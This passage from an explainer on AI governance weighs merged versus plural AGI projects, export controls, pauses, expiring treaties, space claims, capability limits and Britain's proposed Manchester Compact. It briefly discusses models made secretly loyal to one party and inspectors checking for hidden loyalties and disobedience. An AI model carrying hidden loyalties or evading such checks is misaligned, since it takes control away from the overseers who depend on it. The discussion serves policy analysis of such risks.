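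When the two worlds are this close in value, making one of them more likely achieves little. Under the starting guess, if there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody dominates, cutting that chance to 10 per cent adds only 0.008 to the expected value. Raising the chance that a dominant actor is good from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.03, and halving the plural order's chance of ruin adds 0.021. People who are unsure which world is better should therefore look first for policies that improve both.

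### When waiting is worth something

In the third case, waiting improves the plural order, for example because inspectors learn how to verify treaties. Waiting is worthwhile only if the danger doesn't grow too much in the meantime. With $v$ at 0.7, the plural order is again the worse choice once the chance of ruin exceeds 29 per cent.

Waiting can also have option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose that the chance of ruin is 20 per cent and $v$ is 0.6, but a plural order that survives will find out whether a proposed ruler is good. It can then accept a good one and reject a bad one, so waiting is worth

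$$0.8\,(0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6)=0.64$$

That beats both accepting the ruler now (0.50) and ruling out a single authority forever (0.48). The choice stays open only in a plural order, because a dominant actor could later share its power but nobody else could force it to.

The figure of 0.64 is too high because it assumes people would learn for certain whether a ruler was good, which they never would. If their verdict were right 70 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.52. If it were right 60 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.48, less than accepting the ruler now. The verdict could not improve their decision in that case, because a ruler they judged good would have a 60 per cent chance of being good, which is no better than the plural order they already had.

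Delay has no option value if a rival will take power before anyone finds the answer, or if countries in a plural order make irreversible choices in the meantime. For example, countries that used the time to claim star systems would stay independent but lose most of their options.

### One AGI project or several

Some plans would merge the leading American and allied AI companies into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how this would affect racing, security and power in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

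A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. But merging would also end the competition that leads companies to look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China could be good or bad. Pooling every company's chips would help the United States build a larger lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill estimates that pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, was growing by 10 to 30 times a year. At those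 rates, a tripling would give the United States a one-time gain of four to six months of progress.

China could cancel the gain by pooling its own chips, and might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of new ones. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project down, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

The security case for merging projects is also uncertain. Suppose three projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance a year of having a model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a merged project with the same defences. But the merged project would be a more valuable target, and if spies tried hard enough to raise its risk to 30 per cent, it would lose this advantage. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason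 in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, but they say they are not security experts.

They are most confident about how a merger would affect power. It would remove the outsiders best able to notice that a model was secretly loyal to somebody, reduce the pressure to sell good AI cheaply to everyone else, and tie the project closely to one president. The government could write checks and balances into the project's design, but a monopoly could persuade somebody to change a rule that made it sell its best models. A company with competitors sells them because it would otherwise lose customers.

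Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging the separate AI companies' efforts into a single project would probably do more harm than good. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. People who think the risk is much higher may reasonably prefer a single project if they also think it would be more careful. The conclusion would also change if regulation could not restrain the separate companies, or if China had too few chips to respond.

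They think choosing a good version of either plan matters more than choosing between the plans. A merged project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Separate companies could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. These two designs are similar because both put dangerous training decisions under common control and leave several companies competing for customers.

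### A joint international project

Several governments could share control of one project instead. An alliance would be harder for one leader to capture, and its members could trust promises that they had the power to enforce. MacAskill thinks a project that included China looks extremely infeasible at present, but notes that political climates change, as they did when Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars.

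MacAskill's precedent for such a project is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The permanent agreements took effect four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

Satellites didn't threaten any country's survival, so Intelsat is weak evidence about how governments would share AGI. It does show that a leading country can accept partners in a valuable technology. But the details took nine years to settle, which could be longer than the whole period in which an AGI agreement would matter.

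A joint project can backfire by creating the dominant actor it was meant to prevent, especially if one member houses all the computers. MacAskill suggests that American allies strengthen their position by taking on more of the chip supply chain. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already make essential parts of it. TSMC is building factories in Germany and Japan, and those countries could go further and make the most advanced chips. Because new factories take years to build, a larger share of the supply chain would give the allies leverage with or without a joint project.

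### Access to the best models

Wide access to AI gives more people the means to check those in power, while restricted access keeps dangerous abilities away from attackers. A developer can choose how much access to give. It can sell access through an API, which lets customers' software use a model running on the developer's machines. It can also license copies to approved organisations or publish the model for anyone to download.

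These choices differ in how easily the developer can reverse them. Nobody can recall a published model, so a developer that is unsure about the dangers can start with an API and keep the option to publish later. But an API leaves customers dependent on the developer and its government, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 discovered when American export controls cut them off. Publishing a model slightly behind the best would give people a model that nobody could take away, at less risk than publishing the best.

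Hadshar and Davidson suggest two rules to stop a leading AI developer from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to offer cheap API access to models close to its best, and sell other developers copies of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. At the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a tenfold gap is about 8 to 12 months of progress. The best open models are already closer to the leaders than that, so the second rule would hardly matter now. It would matter more if progress sped up, because it limits the gap in computing power instead of the gap in time. If effective computing power grew tenfold in one month during an intelligence explosion, the leader would have to sell models only a month old.

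Both rules could spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. A seller would have to remove knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon, and be confident that buyers could not restore it. The rules would also fail if the leader could hide its best model, so inspectors would have to know what the company had trained.

Access inside government matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse found in 2025 that British and American officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best models available to the public. A regulator with worse AI than the company it regulates will struggle to understand what the company is doing. Governments could fix this by approving secure versions in advance and training staff to use them, without settling how widely everyone else should have access.

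### Chip export controls

Export controls on advanced chips slow foreign developers and lengthen the leader's lead. Supporters argue that an autocracy with the best AI might dominate the world, and that a large enough lead lets a democracy stop for safety without being overtaken. The controls are also easier to enforce than limits on software, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them.

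But the controls guarantee only the lead, which the leading country could use to race further ahead. MacAskill warns that even a democracy might become autocratic once its government no longer needed people's labour. The controls can also encourage a rival to build its own chip industry, and broad ones would delay the benefits of AI in poor countries that threaten nobody. Good security matters as much as the controls, since a rival that stole a finished model would wipe out much of the lead even if it bought no chips.

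MacAskill favours targeted controls and opposes building huge American data centres in autocratic countries. If the supply chain is also spread among allies, these measures would hold back autocracies while keeping the United States dependent on those allies. Controls without a shared supply chain do more to help one country dominate, so whether they are desirable depends on what other powers the leading country's allies and citizens keep.

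### A slower pace

Slower progress would postpone many of the decisions that could settle the future. It would also give the public time to understand what was happening and object. But whoever slows down alone may fall behind. If a developer three months ahead stops for six weeks and nobody else does, it loses half its lead.

MacAskill is more hopeful about agreements between governments than this suggests. Leaders who are already powerful have little reason to want an economy that doubles every six months and might produce a new world order. The United States and China would also probably learn through spying if the other sped up, and each could respond in time unless the intelligence explosion was very fast.

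The countries could limit how many chips or power stations each built in a year. Power stations are easy to see, so one country could keep to a limit for a year and wait for the other to do the same. Software progress is much harder to detect, because a few researchers might find a better algorithm using computers they already had. For software, inspectors could instead check that people still approved important steps in AI research. Human approval would slow the research and keep somebody responsible for it.

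A pause can backfire if developers keep stockpiling chips. When the pause ends, they could use them all at once and cause the sudden jump it was meant to prevent. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider speeding up progress now, so that fewer easy improvements remain when AI begins to automate research. This would spread the same progress over a longer period. But it would also bring the danger closer, and developers would welcome it as an excuse to do what they already wanted. It makes sense only if we are confident that the later slowdown would follow.

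### Commitments that expire

Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. MacAskill similarly wants major new laws and institutions for AI to lapse after a set time unless people renew them. This would keep options open on questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have.

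Calendar dates may be the wrong way to set when a law expires. If AI produced a century of technological progress in ten years, a 20-year law would have to last through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. The law would then expire sooner as AI used more computing, but somebody would have to measure all that computing, and the people affected would still need time to think.

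An expiry date can also help the most powerful actor. Suppose a leading state promises for ten years to share the benefits of AI and respect its neighbours' borders. If it becomes dominant in year eight, it can wait two years and refuse to renew the promise. It is safer for special powers to expire automatically and for protections to continue until everyone they protect agrees to end them. For example, an emergency AI agency would close unless its members voted to keep it, but their right to leave would remain.

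### Rules for space resources

Rules for space could stop a country from turning a temporary lead into permanent ownership. MacAskill proposes delaying large claims in the solar system, and allowing missions beyond it only with broad international approval or for verified scientific purposes. Humanity would lose little by waiting, given how long the universe will last, and better AI could help people decide how to share resources in space.

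Governments have an opportunity to do this soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Few diplomats now care who owns distant stars, so a clause about them might pass without much argument. The 1967 treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies contain nearly all the resources.

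The United States is the main obstacle, because it has a permissive policy on private mining and its companies have the most to gain from early claims. MacAskill suggests a rule that would begin only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept this more easily because it would cost them nothing today. But after reaching that threshold, the space economy would need fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's. Governments would have more than six years to enforce the rule if it doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. The trigger would have to be lower, or inspectors would have to be ready before it was reached.

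### Signs that a policy is backfiring

All these policies depend on how other people respond, so whoever adopts one should decide in advance what would count as failure.

| Policy | Sign that it is working | Sign that it is backfiring |
|---|---|---|
| One merged project | Outsiders can buy models nearly as good as its own | China merges its projects too, or the best models stay inside the government |
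| Several projects | Companies expose one another's safety failures | Companies shorten their tests whenever a rival releases a model |
| Joint international project | Smaller members sometimes outvote the largest | One member runs all the computers, or excluded countries form a rival bloc |
| Wide access | Defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them | Serious attacks by individuals rise after each release |
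| Chip export controls | The leader spends its extra time on safety | Rivals' own chips catch up while the leader goes faster |
| Slower pace | Inspectors can account for the chips | Developers stockpile chips or move research out of sight |
| Commitments that expire | Members change the terms at renewal | The strongest member stalls until other people's protections lapse |
| Rules for space | Companies ask for approval before making claims | Companies rush to make claims before the rule begins |

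Some of these signs would appear too late for a country to change its policy. For example, it might learn of a hidden project only after the project had succeeded. Measures that give outsiders early information, such as evaluators working inside companies, therefore support nearly every other policy here.

### Why early agreements are easier to reach

Rivals have more reason to share power before they know who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race for superintelligence and China has a 20 per cent chance. They could race for everything or agree to split the world's resources 80 to 20. If each country values a share $x$ of those resources at $\sqrt{x}$, so that each additional gain matters less than the one before, the two options have the following expected values for each country.

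| | Race | Agreement to share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before the race | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| China, before the race | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| United States, after winning | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Both sides prefer the agreement beforehand, even if racing carries no risk of war. But once the United States has won, it would rather keep everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same argument about domestic politics. Nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but those who came close to having that power would start to resist limits on it.

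An early promise is useful only if the winner has to keep it. While they still have a reason to, governments could make such a promise more credible by giving allies bargaining power, such as their own chip factories, so that those allies don't have to rely on the winner's gratitude.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an opposing view about timing from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win the AI race and China knew it. The United States would leave China alone and share the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI.

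The United States would probably get better terms by making its offer late. But China would have strong reasons to steal, sabotage or attack before then, and little reason to trust the offer when it came. Aschenbrenner expects China to be a formidable competitor, so the United States may never win the decisive victory that his plan requires before it makes an offer. A late offer is still better than none, and a country could make an early offer and keep it open.

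Many other chances to act will disappear. AI researchers can now refuse to work for a reckless company, but they will lose that influence when AI can do their jobs. New treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, strong measures against a self-reinforcing lead worked much better when taken early than when taken late.

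Some problems should wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for technologies such as nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, when people will have much better advice. People today also don't need to decide what to do with other galaxies, though they do need to stop anyone from making that decision alone.

Governments could agree in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, to avoid arguing about when the intelligence explosion has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the company's research is done by AI. An outside body would have to check such figures before governments could safely attach obligations to them.

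### Altman's warnings about concentrated control

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman wrote that a few companies could control superintelligence, or people could hold power in a decentralised way, which he thought much better. He wanted the key decisions to be made through democratic processes, and not only by AI laboratories. In August he warned again about concentrated control, this time to the podcaster David Senra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports a belief that Altman was referring to his rival, Dario Amodei.

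OpenAI's main answer is to put AI in as many hands as possible. This spreads the use of AI, and people with good AI advisers could better understand and resist what powerful organisations were doing. It spreads control much less, because OpenAI still trains the models and can change or withdraw them. Altman named no body that could overrule the company. He also wrote that there might be periods when OpenAI had to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". That may be sensible if a model could help someone make a pathogen, but OpenAI would apparently decide when such a period had begun.

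A choice between companies and people also leaves out governments, although most of the estimated risk of rule by a tiny group involves a head of government. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* includes governments among those who should not concentrate power. Dean Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but gave a personal view in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which argued for a balance in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. Ball accepted that spreading AI as widely as possible would not achieve this, because a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also be out of balance. Ball wants collective action against such dangers to be as narrow as possible, which would make it harder for its enforcers to gain wider powers.

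### Agreed limits on capability

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, and said that OpenAI's competitive position had suffered when it paused its most capable models in September.

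They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $n$ points, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A language model's perplexity falls as it gives the correct words higher probabilities. It would be 10 if the model gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, and 5 if the probability were one in five. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity scores in 2026. A few days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this as a real sacrifice, since it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

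Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. But he also explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) why perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, so two models could have the same perplexity even if one company had spent ten times as much on that later stage and produced a far more capable agent. Perplexity is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. A limit would need several measures, including tests of the finished model.

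A limit could spread power by giving followers time to catch up. If the leader had to stop at a certain level for a year, a developer six months behind could reach the same level. But a limit could also entrench today's companies. Suppose that proving a model safe costs $500 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 1 per cent of its revenue on this, while a newcomer with $1 billion would spend half. Requiring this proof only from developers who want to pass the limit would protect smaller developers below it, but they would still struggle to join the leaders above it. A public body that paid for the tests would reduce this problem.

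Altman and Brockman left out the most important details: what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, and who would punish companies that broke the rules. If the leading companies settled these among themselves, they would decide how fast everyone else could advance. They could also call a rival's model unsafe merely because it was inconvenient. The plan would spread power more if governments and independent evaluators set the tests, and if the limits also covered models that companies used only internally. Otherwise, a company could keep its public models within the limit while its internal models advanced faster.

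### The Manchester Compact

In September, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, thought governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, he set out the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

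Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. These measures are needed because Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

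The compact would give governments without leading AI companies some influence over governments that have them. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it suits a deal to slow both countries down better than an alliance of democracies would. But most countries are not members, and the G20 cannot force its members to keep their commitments. An agreement that the United States or China could ignore would mostly restrain companies in other countries, which might widen the lead of whichever country ignored it.

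The principle of human control also doesn't specify which humans would have control. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would satisfy it, and so would a company whose board controlled the only superintelligence. OpenAI's promise that people will stay in control has the same gap. Independent checks could help close it if inspectors looked for secret loyalties as well as disobedience and reported to several governments, not just the company's host government. Negotiators could also require that no single official be able to redirect a country's military AI. Governments would find this much harder to accept than a ban on runaway machines, because it would limit their own power too.
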